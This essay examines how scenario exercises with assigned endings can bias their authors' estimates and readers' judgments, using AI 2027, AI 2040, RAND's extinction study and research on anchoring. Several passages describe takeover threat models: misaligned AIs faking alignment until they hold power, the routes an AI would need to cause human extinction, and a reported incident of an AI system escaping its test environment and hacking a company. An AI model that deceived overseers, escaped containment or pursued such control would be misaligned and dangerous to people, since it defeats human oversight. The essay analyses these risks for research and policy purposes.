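# Scenario exercises with an assigned conclusion: do their estimates drift, and how should readers discount them?

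## What does it mean to assign a scenario exercise its conclusion?

A scenario exercise is a structured attempt, written or played, to work out in detail how a future could unfold. Armies run them as war games, companies run them as strategy workshops, and researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) publish them as long, dated narratives. Many exercises leave the ending open. In others, the organiser assigns a conclusion, which is an ending or thesis fixed before the work starts that the participants have to make plausible. For example, one group might have to explain how a government's plan fails, and another might have to describe how the arrival of advanced AI turns out well. Both groups may work carefully, but a reader can't tell from the ending whether they thought it likely, because they had to reach it either way.

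### Plausible futures and probable ones

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a good deal of agreement, though scholars of scenario planning often complain that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. The shared definition is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work there, which belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A story commissioned on its own, with its ending assigned, is not part of such a set.

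The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is one such set, with five futures for policymakers. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, though Open Frontier has far more disruption and misuse. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Workers mostly stay involved in Augmented Growth, but AI displaces them from most tasks in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, pose severe risks.

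These five scenarios were not chosen for their likelihood. For the first edition, in 2023, the office gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition rewrites the narratives, separates labour displacement from AI adoption as a sixth uncertainty, and adds the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks with opportunities. It still does not estimate how likely the scenarios are.

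The omission is deliberate and common in the field. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, hold that a useful scenario is "plausible, not probable", because planners turn to scenarios when the future is too uncertain for anyone to judge what is probable. The oil company Shell avoided probabilities in its scenario work in the 1970s and 1980s because they require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can draw up for the long-range future. The British scenarios are not mutually exclusive either. The office expects the real future to mix elements of all five, or to pass from one into another, so five percentages that add up to 100 would make little sense.

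A further, practical argument is that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Planners therefore do better to prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly where preparation is limited.

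Plausibility and probability are hard to separate cleanly. According to *Understanding "plausibility"*, a paper on scenarios for emerging technologies, the field has no agreed definition of plausibility, its main criterion. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) questions whether the distinction is useful. Scenario reports also tend to make claims about likelihood after setting it aside. The Government Office for Science declined to estimate likelihood, yet its key findings state that AI systems in 2030 will "likely operate even more autonomously" than today. That is a forecast, and readers may well take the scenarios for forecasts too.

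### Four kinds of brief

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether their user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target set in advance. To show where an assigned conclusion enters, we can sort exercises by what the organiser has fixed before anyone starts, which gives four kinds of brief.

An open forecast fixes only the question. A forecaster asked when AI will match most people at most cognitive tasks may give any date or range of dates, and events will eventually show how accurate the answer was.

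A fixed premise is a starting situation that participants must accept, while the ending stays open. Departments use the British scenarios this way when a policy team takes one of the five worlds as given and asks what it would mean for its own area. The scenarios themselves also start from the premise that the UK government does not intervene, so that officials can test interventions against them. Any estimate from such an exercise is conditional on the premise. Take-Off, for example, describes harms in a world without a British policy response, and the office notes that better futures are possible with the right response.

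When a scenario exercise has a fixed ending, participants know where the story stops and must work backwards to find a route there. The ending can be good or bad. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes backcasting, in which participants work out the steps that would deliver a preferred future. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes "what if" analysis, in which they imagine that a plan has failed and work out what might have caused the failure. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI strategy, similarly distinguishes a threat model, which describes a path to an existential catastrophe, from a theory of victory, which describes a path to avoiding one.

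An exercise can assign participants a thesis to defend or attack, for example that a plan is unsound or that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. Participants may use any argument and need not tell a story.

Real exercises mix these kinds of assigned conclusion. In 2025, planners at Unum Ltd., a British provider of employee benefits, gave workshop groups cards that each stated one side of a hypothesis, such as "AI contributes to widespread job displacement". The groups then had to map events that could plausibly lead to a specific set of outcomes by 2040. Each group was therefore assigned both a thesis (the card) and an ending (the outcomes). Ramírez and colleagues present this as a way to unsettle executives' assumptions about the future, which didn't require anyone to believe the card.

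The British scenarios are also a mixed case. Their users receive a premise, but their drafters worked, in effect, towards endings. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both end with AI capability at the lowest score on a five-point scale, but for different reasons. In Slow Burn, progress stalls for lack of computing power, good data and better model designs; in Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. If writers can find such different believable explanations for the same ending, the plausibility of an explanation is weak evidence that events will unfold that way. A reader of AI 2027 or AI 2040, two detailed stories about advanced AI, therefore needs to know what brief the writers were given.

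### Red teams, advocates and steelmen

Organisers who assign a conclusion can frame the task in several ways. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or belief, or to play the opponent. The UK Ministry of Defence uses "red team" only for the attackers, calls the group playing the opponent a "red cell", and warns that people often confuse the two; ordinary usage covers both. A devil's advocate is a person whom a group appoints to argue against its view, whether or not that person disagrees with it. In assigned advocacy, as in a debating contest, speakers defend whichever side the organisers give them. A steelman is the strongest version of a position that someone who does not hold it can construct.

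| Framing | Who picks the conclusion? | What counts as success? | Does anyone argue back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team attacking a plan | Whoever commissions the attack | A flaw that the planners must take seriously | Often the planners, once the attack is finished |
| Red team playing the opponent | The organiser picks the role; the ending may stay open | Achieving the opponent's aims under the rules | The other side, move by move |
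| Devil's advocate | The group, by holding a view to oppose | The group re-examines its view | The group |
| Assigned advocacy | The organiser, or a coin toss | A judge or audience finds the case convincing | Usually an opposing advocate |
| Steelman | The people who already hold the position | Those people recognise their best case | Nobody, unless the author invites them |

None of these tasks rewards an accurate probability. A red team that reports a sound plan may seem to have done its job badly, and a debater who concedes that the other side is probably right loses. An opponent can at least expose weak steps in public, whereas someone writing a "what if" analysis alone is the only judge of whether each step holds. In a game, an adjudicator (a person, rulebook or AI) decides whether each move succeeds, and an adjudicator with a preferred ending can be lenient with moves that lead to it.

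In adversarial collaboration, by contrast, people who sincerely disagree work together on a test or question they agreed on in advance, and nobody assigns them a conclusion.

### A good story, its probability and the probability of its ending

Readers of a finished scenario easily confuse its plausibility with the probability of the exact story or the probability of its outcome. Plausibility is how well the steps fit with each other and with what people know about the world. The probability of the exact story is the chance that every step happens, while the probability of the outcome is the chance that the same ending comes about by any route.

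Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks safe. The whole sequence has a chance of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. The outcome can only be as likely as the story or likelier, because

P(outcome) = P(this story) + P(outcome by any other route).

Adding an uncertain detail to a story lowers its probability but may make it more convincing. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of its estimates was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and its mean was 0.47 percent.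 This was more than three times as high, even though a suspension occurs in every case where both events occur. Students showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, putting the probability of a deadly flood somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent and that of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 percent.

Different people judged the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the reader of a single scenario is in the same position, with only one version and nothing to compare it with. The essay *Burdensome Details*, which discusses the Istanbul result, adds that people who correct themselves when they see both versions side by side have fixed little beyond that one problem.

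Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. The influence of an earlier number on a later estimate is called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman also describe an error in the opposite direction. A careful plan may fail in many ways, each unlikely, but a story follows only one chain of events. A red team that describes a single far-fetched failure may therefore lead readers to underestimate the overall chance of failure.

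### One-sided selection and drift

The problems described so far come from how people read a story. An assigned conclusion adds two more. With one-sided selection, the output contains only what supports that conclusion, whatever the participants believe. With drift, the participants' own probabilities shift towards it.

Selection can mislead even when the author's judgement is faultless. Suppose an engineer is perfectly calibrated, so when she gives projects a 20 percent chance of running late, exactly one in five does. A ministry asks her whether a new bridge will be late. She starts by giving delay a 50 percent chance, then finds ten independent facts of equal strength, four suggesting that the bridge will be late and six that it will be on time.

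The calculation is easier with odds. A probability, p, is a share of all cases, while odds compare the cases for with the cases against, p/(1−p). A probability of 20 percent is therefore odds of 1 to 4. Suppose each fact pointing to delay doubles the odds of delay and each fact pointing the other way halves them. The factor of two is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the engineer starts at odds of 1 to 1, four doublings and six halvings bring her to 1 to 4, a 20 percent probability of delay.

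Now the ministry asks her to write about how the bridge ends up late. She uses the four facts that point to delay and leaves out the other six. A reader who also starts at even odds, and who assumes her story includes everything she knows, doubles the odds four times and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the ministry had asked for a story in which the bridge is finished on time, the same reader would have seen only the other six facts and put the odds of delay at 1 to 64, or below 2 percent. Neither story would contain a false sentence, and the engineer would still put the chance of delay at 20 percent.

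Drift would be a change in what the engineer herself believes. Suppose that after a week spent explaining the delay, she privately raises its probability to one in three, though she has learned no new fact that justifies the change. Anchoring could be the cause, if the ministry's brief or an early draft left a figure in her mind. Another possible cause is the explanation effect, in which people judge an outcome more probable after explaining how it could happen. A reader who suspects selection can ask for the missing facts or for the engineer's honest estimate, but if she has drifted, her honest estimate will also be too high.

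Percentage points are a poor measure of such shifts, because one point is a much larger change near zero than near 50 percent. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), put the shifts on a common scale. The engineer moved from 20 percent, which is ln(0.25) = −1.39, to one in three, which is ln(0.5) = −0.69. That is a shift of 0.69, the same as for any doubling of the odds. A rise from 1 to 2 percent is a shift of about the same size, 0.70, while a rise from 50 to 51 percent is a shift of only 0.04.

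An estimate can change for good reason during the exercise, as it should if the engineer learns that the steel supplier has gone bankrupt. To separate learning from the effect of the assignment, an experimenter can give two comparable groups the same facts, assign them opposite conclusions, and record everyone's estimates before and after the exercise. If each group moves towards its assigned conclusion, the facts cannot explain the difference, because both groups had the same ones.

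## Which AI scenarios were written towards a fixed ending?

The best-known AI scenarios had no control group, so nobody can measure exactly how writing towards a fixed ending affected their writers' beliefs. But several writers disclosed what they had fixed before they started, and one team published odds for the future it recommended and for the alternatives. These disclosures and odds show which endings the writers chose in advance and, in a few cases, whether they believed in them.

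### AI 2027 and its second ending

*AI 2027* (2025), published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the non-profit AI Futures Project, is a story with dated events about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2027 OpenBrain's AI systems take over its research, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, soon follows. The team say they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again, without trying to reach any particular ending. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, told Lawfare that each step was the team's best guess at the most likely continuation. On this account the first branch was an open forecast, although a long sequence of events can be unlikely overall even if each step is the most likely one to follow the last.

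The first branch ends with misaligned AI in control after a race between the United States and China. The authors then wrote a second branch, the "slowdown", because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The second branch, which went through several iterations, therefore had a fixed ending, at least in outline, and the authors told readers so.

The two endings depend on different conditions. At the fork, OpenBrain is using its Agent-4 system to speed up research fifty-fold without knowing whether the system is misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The race ending, in which OpenBrain keeps going, requires that Agent-4 is misaligned, that people miss this or act too late, and that the AIs keep pretending to be aligned until they have enough power to stop pretending. The slowdown ending requires that the company slows down when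 delay would hurt it most, that researchers find and fix the fault in time, that the competitor doesn't overtake them meanwhile, and that whoever then controls the repaired systems uses them tolerably well.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls AI 2027's slowdown branch a "hail mary pass" that shows a good outcome is possible in theory. Even that branch is hopeful only compared with the other. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, sums up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

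The AI 2027 team's later estimates suggest that its members did not consider the scenario's two endings equally likely, though a reader who sees them side by side may. In 2026 they gave odds for a "Plan C", in which the leading laboratory slows down briefly for safety, and they referred readers to AI 2027's slowdown ending for what happens next. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed summary from a Japanese consultancy, reports that Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at roughly 70 percent, while Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about half. These four people wrote the content of AI 2027. Their estimates came a year later and assume a start in 2029, so they do not apply exactly to the earlier scenario, but none of the four seems to have believed, after writing the hopeful ending, that a short slowdown would probably work.

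The year in the title, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of such AI when the team began writing, meaning he gave even odds of it arriving by then. By publication his median had moved to 2028 and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035, as Hamamoto reports, but the story kept its date. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had evidently taken the date for a firmer prediction than it was. Kokotajlo's estimate drifted away from the story's date while he was writing, and it later reached 2030 before returning to about 2028.

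Both endings also fall after the period that the team trusted most. The group starts its tabletop games based on the scenario in April 2027 because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. After that, governments may consider extreme moves. On the same page, the group offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast. These payments are a sensible remedy for one-sided selection because they bring in scenarios that the authors had no reason to write.

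### The case for scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published between the group's two big scenarios, explains why anyone should write a scenario towards an ending they want. The method is to take a policy proposal and try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The group argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail this test, and that a writer who can't produce such a scenario should treat that as a serious warning.

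Some proposals sound appealing but turn out to have little content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may have no idea who would do what. Other proposals stop too early. A government that aims to beat China to advanced AI also needs to know what it would do with a one-year lead. Retraining schemes assume that AI, like earlier technologies, will leave displaced workers other jobs to move into, which would be wrong if AI could do those jobs too. Writers may also notice that they have assumed, without giving a reason, that some company or country will ignore its own interests.

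Liability law is the group's example of a policy that can fail to address the problem at all. Suppose OpenBrain has reached the fork in AI 2027, with a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and a competitor close behind. A law that makes developers pay for harm may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to help the company choose what to do now. The group concedes that a defender of liability could reasonably be thinking of a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or could propose the law as part of a larger package. In that case, the exercise would at least have shown which future the defender was worried about.

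The AI Futures Project says that a plausible success story is not enough to make a policy good. It compares the story to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a builder who can't produce a blueprint, but shouldn't hire a builder just for producing one.

When a team tries to write a success story for a policy, failure can be stronger evidence than success. In an invented example, the team can write a plausible story for 90 percent of sound policies and 60 percent of unsound ones. A failure multiplies the odds that the policy is sound by 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, and a success multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A reader who started at even odds would then put the probability that the policy is sound at 20 percent after a failure and 60 percent after a success. Both results become weaker evidence as the writers get better at rescuing bad policies. If they could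 write a plausible story for 85 percent of unsound policies, the same reader would end at 40 percent after a failure and 51 percent after a success.

The group concedes four drawbacks. A story doesn't show which events its writers are sure of, because it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability", and readers may get stuck on details that don't matter. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing concretely can make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. They can also anchor on the one scenario they wrote. The group calls this perhaps the biggest risk, and in a footnote mentions the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate easily imagined events as likelier.

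The last two drawbacks are forms of drift, and the group named them before it published its next scenario. It proposed outside reviewers, policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and several scenarios with different starting points. Reviewers and extra scenarios can show readers what one story leaves out. It is harder to tell whether they also correct the writers' own estimates, because nobody recorded those estimates before the writing began.

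### AI 2040: a recommendation with odds attached

In July 2026 the group applied this method to its own policy. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. They declare their computing hardware, pause the training of new models and let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Research resumes openly in 2030. The participating countries pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. In 2040 they begin a careful move to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived around 2030.

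*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's launch post, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo said in his Lawfare interview that the story is deliberately a bit optimistic because it assumes the government follows the authors' recommendations. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed to the new scenario, wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" but its rivals still have to behave believably.

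On that description, AI 2040 has a fixed premise, wise American policy, and everything after it is a forecast of the consequences. But the drafting did not run strictly forward from the premise. At one stage the authors wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had built an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. The group presents this as a success for scenario scrutiny, because it changed which policies the authors wanted governments to pursue now. That seems fair, but a writer with a fixed ending would also deal with an obstacle by adding a helpful event earlier in the story. The change made the scenario more coherent, but it also added another event that has to happen for the scenario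 to come true.

The authors did far more than most scenario writers to separate their recommendation from their beliefs. Five of them estimated how likely the United States was to follow each of the main strategies. Lifland also estimated how each strategy would turn out if the country attempted it from early 2029. The table uses the figures Hamamoto gives from the authors' supplement.

| Strategy | What the United States does | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | Chance of avoiding takeover, if tried | Chance of a great future, if tried |
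|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and opens up AI research | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| Plan B | Sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Plan C+ | Slows its own laboratories through regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| Plan C | Leaves the leading laboratory to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| Plan D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

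Another option, Plan S, would halt the development of more capable AI indefinitely. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect such an agreement to break down and the race to resume. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

All five AI 2040 authors rated Plan D, the race, as the most likely strategy. None gave the future they had spent a year working on more than a 15 percent chance. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That position is consistent with the low estimates. The amount of detail in AI 2040 is therefore not a sign of its authors' confidence.

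Readers can still mistake a conditional estimate for an overall one. Hamamoto first reported 42 percent as the team's estimated chance of success, but that figure applies only if the United States attempts Plan A. Hamamoto corrected the article in October 2026 after going back to the supplement. Multiplying 42 percent by the 3 to 15 percent chance that the plan happens gives a probability of about 1 to 6 percent that Plan A happens and the future is great. This is rough because it combines one author's estimate with a range of estimates from five authors. The exact story, with its dated chapters and its Chinese data centres in Canada, must be much less likely.

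We can only roughly check whether writing a hopeful story made its authors more hopeful. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, had already published takeover risks for a similar set of plans, from 7 percent under a Plan A with strong international cooperation to 75 percent under a Plan E with almost no safety effort (Greenblatt 2025). In the 2026 supplement, the individual authors' estimates for Plan A implied a takeover risk of 19 to 30 percent. If Greenblatt's estimate is in that range, he became more pessimistic about the plan while helping to write its success story, unless the two documents define the plan differently.

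The other comparison comes from the weeks after publication. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare in August 2026, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered that of Plan D from 30 to 20 percent, shifts of 0.22 and 0.54 in log-odds. Frazier linked the changes to an incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which about a thousand employees of AI companies asked that the government be able to slow development. Some change was reasonable given these new facts, but an outsider can't tell whether a forecaster who had not spent a year on Plan A would have changed their estimates as much.

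### What the critics of Plan A said

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had critiqued drafts of Plan A for its authors, called his published objection "selective optimism". According to Mowshowitz, Ngo sees the scenario as an optimistic forecast in which readers can't tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. If something unattractive happens in the story, the authors may approve of it, or they may think nothing better is achievable. Many other readers reported the same difficulty.

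The handover to AI in 2040 supports the objection. Mowshowitz writes that Ngo and the authors would prefer a slower handover, but a reader would naturally assume from the title that the authors want it to happen in 2040. Alexander says the move to superintelligence comes soon after the handover just for narrative flow, and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them that long. Ngo had recommended taking the dates out, but Mowshowitz disagreed because critics would then have complained that there were none.

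Larsen, who led the project, replied that a supplement separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. That answers Ngo for anyone who reads the supplement, but most people will know the plan from a few sentences about it. Kokotajlo conceded more to Ngo, who had also argued that the scenario reinforces a harmful idea of AI as a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "maybe he's right about that", although the authors had used the idea because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would realistically come first and make the deal easier to reach.

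In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply stipulate the political change on which the policy depends. He says the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. He also thinks the scenario gives each country the other's strengths, with America acquiring Chinese-style command over industry and China acquiring American-style openness to auditors. He points out that the scenario's own authors put the chance of the deal failing or being badly weakened within a decade at about 48 percent.

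This objection is right about what the story can test. Because the story assumes a wise American government, it can show whether the plan would then hold together, but not whether such a government is likely. The authors estimated that likelihood separately, at 3 to 15 percent. The phrase "plausible enough to aim for" is the weak point, because it describes the whole plan, including the part the authors assumed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the scenario ignores a simpler outcome, in which the American government takes over the AI companies, although the story's politics would give it strong reasons to. Plan B comes close to this, since Hamamoto describes it as putting the major laboratories' staff, computing power and algorithms into one project under the president's ultimate control.

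Others defended the scenario's reliance on unlikely events. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted by Mowshowitz, at first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right, but on reflection decided that the problem was just very hard and that this was the best plan available. Mowshowitz adds that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely. Both points are sound, but neither makes Plan A more probable. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, places the narrative halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty, and its individual events deserve about that much trust.

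### A contest that required a hopeful future

AI 2040 fixed one government's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, fixed far more in its 2022 worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 where artificial general intelligence (AI with a human-like range of abilities) had existed for at least five years, the major powers had kept an uneasy balance, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. Each team wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to questions about how its world worked.

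The institute wanted to give people hopeful futures to think about and work towards, and an open brief might well have produced mostly disasters. Because the rule required hopeful endings, they are not evidence of how likely such futures are. Readers can still compare the routes to 2045, because each entry's timeline had to cover the years in between. If many teams working separately needed the same lucky event to get there, that event deserves attention from anyone who wants the same result.

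### RAND's attempt to break its own hypothesis

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research institute, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. The researchers were sceptical of the threat and tried to prove themselves wrong. For each of three means of destruction, they asked what it would take to kill every human being, including isolated survivors, and what an AI would have to do to bring that about.

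The nuclear scenario did not disprove the hypothesis. People are too numerous and too widely spread for existing warheads to kill them all directly, and the team judged that fallout and a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors too. The team could not rule out extinction by a pathogen, although a disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and an AI would need another way to reach those who had escaped infection. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, was the other plausible route to extinction. Some industrial gases trap heat thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to manufacture them on an enormous scale without being stopped.

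In every case the AI would also need to aim to cause human extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running without people to maintain it. The team concluded that it could neither show that AI was a definite extinction threat nor rule the threat out.

A brief to falsify one's own view removes one reason for suspicion. When sceptics report that two of three routes are plausible, readers can give that more weight than the same report from people who had always expected it. The nuclear result deserves less of this credit because it matched what the sceptics already believed. They may have searched hard, but they also decided when to stop searching.

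The wording of the hypothesis also helps the sceptics. "Conclusively" is a very high standard for any story about the future, and a threat that falls short of it can still be worth a great deal of effort to prevent. The search also covered three methods that people already understand. A system much more capable than its investigators might find a fourth, and no list of known methods can rule that out. Defenders of the study can fairly reply that nobody can examine an unspecified method, and that a claim no investigation could count against is a poor basis for policy.

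The brief does not protect against drift either. Anyone who spends months working out how an engineered disease might reach the last survivors could experience the explanation effect, whatever they hoped to find. The RAND team asked whether extinction was possible but did not estimate its probability, so its report contains no estimate that could have drifted.

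## Does working towards a fixed ending raise the estimate?

Nobody has rerun AI 2027 or AI 2040 with the opposite ending, but psychologists have run much smaller comparisons of this kind since the 1970s. They gave people a number or an outcome to think about and then asked for an estimate. The estimate usually moved towards that number or outcome, even though the people had no position to defend. One cause is anchoring, which is supported by a very large body of evidence. The other is the explanation effect, which has been tested in fewer experiments but is closer to what scenario writers do.

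### A number considered beforehand

In the best-known anchoring experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got a 10 and 45 percent in the group that got a 65. Everyone could see that chance had picked the number, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

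An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by far too little. Scenario writers produce the same kind of provisional figure when they put a tentative date in a first draft.

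Expertise offers little protection against anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study of trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. The judges read the file of a rape case along with a sentencing demand from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months. Similarly, estate agents valuing a house had a ten-page booklet of relevant facts, but their valuations still moved towards a listing price that the researchers had set above or below the appraised value.

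Other studies in the chapter found the effect a week after people had considered the anchor, and in estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. Warning people about the bias, and even telling them its direction, did not remove it. A scenario team therefore shouldn't assume that knowing about anchoring protects it from the bias.

These findings have replicated better than most in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 well-known experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and the four anchoring questions produced some of the largest effects. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 2,601 measured effects, found that high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 0.825 standard deviations on average. The difference stayed large after a correction for unpublished failures.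 If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average person with a high anchor gives a higher figure than about 80 percent of the people with a low one. But almost 94 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular exercise.

### Why the number sticks

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. That fits the multiplication problem, but it fits less well when the anchor is already a believable answer and people have no reason to adjust. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed another mechanism, selective accessibility. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65 percent, people first test whether it could be 65 percent. They recall facts that would fit, such as that Africa is a huge continent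 with more countries than they can name. When they then make their own estimate, those facts come to mind most easily.

A later experiment looked for these facts directly. German participants compared the average price of a car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then identified words on a screen as quickly as possible. After the high figure they were faster to recognise names such as Mercedes and BMW, and after the low figure they were faster with cheaper makes such as VW. The anchor had changed which cars came to mind most easily. Similarly, comparing the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a number affects later estimates of its height more than estimates of its width, a difference that the number alone can't explain.

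If this account is right, an assigned ending should have some effect on a scenario writer's estimates even if nobody attaches a number to it, because the writer still searches for supporting facts. Participants in anchoring experiments do this without noticing, while a writer whose brief says that the United States and China must sign an agreement does it deliberately, for weeks. Knowing more may strengthen the effect, since Mussweiler and colleagues cite evidence that people with more information about a subject during the comparison show more anchoring.

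Numbers that people merely see in passing seem to have little or no anchoring effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a Replication Index blog post on attempts to reproduce the effect, both reach this conclusion. So a stray figure on a workshop slide is probably harmless, but an organiser who asks the group whether the true value lies above or below that figure takes a greater risk.

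An anchor also has little effect when it brings to mind only what people would have thought of anyway. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, participants who compared New York's average annual temperature with a very high figure then gave higher estimates for winter, but not for summer. A question about summer would have made them think of hot days anyway. By the same logic, an assigned ending should shift a specialist's estimate less if the specialist already considers the facts that support it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* that deliberately looking for reasons against the anchor also reduces its effect.

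Organisers have no known way to select people who resist anchors, because existing measures don't reliably distinguish them from susceptible people. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found this in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, an analysis of more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can unintentionally supply an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate various quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, by giving figures with a 10 or a 90 percent chance of being too high. A second group saw the first group's median figures and judged the odds that each was too high. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. A forecaster who names the year by which advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving may likewise give a different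 probability when someone else names that year.

The differences can be far greater when people have hardly thought about the subject. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey of the public alongside its tournament on existential risk. Respondents who were asked for a percentage gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Others first saw the odds of some very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

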